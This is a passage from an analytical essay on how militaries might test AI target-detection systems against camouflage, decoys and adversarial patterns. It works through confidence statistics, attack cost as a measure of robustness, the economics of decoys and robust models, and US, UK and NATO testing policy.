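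If engagements are independent, 11 successful deceptions in 60 show with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below 30 percent, and 54 reports in 60 show with the same confidence that ordinary detection is above 80 percent. A supplier has to aim well below the 30 percent limit, because a system that is deceived 20 percent of the time has only a 45 percent chance of passing that test, compared with more than 98 percent for one deceived 10 percent of the time. FIDO expects the same of its vendors, who typically build to a stricter standard than required.

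Paragraph 3 stops a supplier from meeting the decoy limit with a model that also rejects half of the real weapons. Paragraph 6 separates weaknesses of the model from limits of the camera. If a thick net hides a truck from everybody, the army gains nothing by rejecting the detector, though planners still need to know what the net costs.

The decoy limit would be hard to meet. In the worked example the system reports 60 percent of replicas, so it would fail at Tier 1. If a better model reported only 30 percent of them and still detected 90 percent of real trucks, the opponent would need 39 replicas instead of 20, at a cost of about $180,000. An army that can't buy such a model could accept the system only where a person checks every report. With the 70 percent rejection rate assumed earlier, only 18 percent of the replicas would get past both the system and the person.

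Testing one hiding method takes at least 180 passes, with 60 each for the treated truck, an untreated truck and a size-matched control. At 40 passes a day, that takes four and a half days of flying and costs $6,750.

### When a defence is worth buying

If the system fails, the supplier may offer a more robust model that finds fewer ordinary targets. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out how much accuracy such a model can afford to lose. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that all errors cost the same:

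acceptable loss of accuracy = ordinary accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

A model that is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks in 1 percent of cases loses at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to them. A robust model must therefore be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth having, even before counting its higher training cost. The paper concludes that most companies do better with an accurate model and safeguards elsewhere in the system.

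For trucks, the formula also needs the deception's success rate. Suppose a detector finds 70 percent of ordinary trucks, 2 percent of trucks carry a pattern, and the pattern hides 30 percent of the patterned trucks the detector would otherwise find. The acceptable loss is then 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.42 percentage points. Few defences are likely to reduce accuracy by so little. If the patterned vehicles were missile launchers and missing one were ten times as serious as missing a truck, the acceptable loss would rise to about 3.6 points.

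However, the share of treated trucks depends on the price of treating them, which makes Raff and colleagues' argument fit war less well than business. An enemy who discovers that $600 of paint and washing protects a truck can soon paint half the fleet. The acceptable loss then rises from 0.42 to 10.5 points. An army should therefore be quicker to pay for a defence against a cheap method than against an expensive one, even if it has seen neither in use.

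### What official documents ask for

US policy already calls for tests that involve an opponent. Directive 3000.09, quoted in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), requires the Pentagon's operational test director to evaluate the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the office oversees under realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The US Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) contains procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods for systems still in development.

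Comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, according to slides on the Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) presented by CSIAC (2025), a department information centre. Evaluators should instead describe a system's capabilities, limits and risks beyond the conditions they tested. A cost figure would suit that purpose because it expresses a limit in terms a commander can compare with an enemy's means.

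The National Academies committee, which advised the US Air Force, judged that the most likely attacks come through computer networks. It warned that camouflage, concealment and deception remain possible even when network defences are strong, and recommended using red teams to look for such weaknesses. It also noted that the Air Force's existing tests can reveal the effect of an attack that pushes performance below the required range. The wording of the requirement therefore matters. If a contract requires 80 percent detection but doesn't mention treated vehicles, a supplier's system can pass without being tested against camouflage nets.

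The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, implements principles that require systems to be reliable, robust and secure. Under NATO's 2021 AI strategy, members are expected to test the safety, security and robustness of AI systems for defined uses throughout each system's life.

None of the requirements described here quantifies the opponent's effort. A system can withstand a $500 attack and fail against a $5,000 one, and under both the British and the NATO principles the buyer decides which matters. Zhang and colleagues make the clearest call for cost estimates, but their advice to the Defense Department is a recommendation, not policy. A buyer should check the detailed procedures that apply to its own programme and, if they don't specify an attack budget, write one into the contract.

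### Objections to using cost

Many of the prices in such a calculation are guesses. With labor at $30 an hour, 90 days of nets for 30 trucks cost $189,000, but at $5 an hour they cost $54,000. The army can reduce this problem by recording hours and materials separately and applying the enemy's wages afterwards. Using points instead of prices doesn't avoid the problem, since the Common Criteria manual describes its own values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for each technology. Still, prices are often less uncertain than success rates. Doubling the price of stripes adds $18,000 to their cost, while learning whether they work can change the estimate of resistance to hiding by almost ten times as much.

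A red team may also be more skilled than an ordinary enemy supply unit, which would make the system look too weak. Or it may miss a trick that soldiers under attack would find in a week, which would make the system look too strong. These errors won't necessarily cancel out. Having ordinary soldiers try the crude methods and specialists try the computed ones would help with both. Reports from the front would help too, which is why the sample clause requires a retest when somebody demonstrates a cheaper deception.

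The objection about rare successes is harder to answer. A single threshold ignores every method that falls short of it, and some of those are worth using. Suppose a $30 dummy fools the system only 5 percent of the time. A hundred of them cost $3,000 and produce five false reports, at $600 each. A $1,000 replica that succeeds 60 percent of the time costs about $1,670 per false report. The dummy would pass unnoticed under a 30 percent limit, yet it is the better buy. For decoys, then, the army should also set a minimum cost per false report:

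cost per false report = cost of one decoy ÷ its success rate

A method that rarely works is less useful for hiding, unless the opponent knows when it will work. An older report by Harvard's Belfer Center warns that adversaries may save an attack for an extremely important moment, so that the system performs normally until the most serious breach. A patch with an average success rate of 6 percent could still be useful for hiding one missile launcher on one night if the opponent knew that the drones would pass low and directly overhead. Buyers of systems that look for such targets should apply the limit to the worst condition as well as to the average, and pay for the extra test flights.

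Publishing the thresholds could help the enemy too. An opponent who reads that a system resists deceptions costing up to $15,000 knows to budget for more, or to try decoys if the threshold covers only hiding. The Belfer Center report describes a similar dilemma about whether to publish protections against attacks, since disclosure can improve an adversary's defences.

Biometric testing offers a partial solution. FIDO publishes its limits and methods, but the laboratory may give the detailed report only to the vendor and FIDO. An army can likewise publish its tiers and statistics but classify the results, the operating conditions and the list of deceptions that worked. It should not copy the rule that laboratories send vendors the recipes for the fakes well before the test, because a supplier could train its model on those particular fakes.
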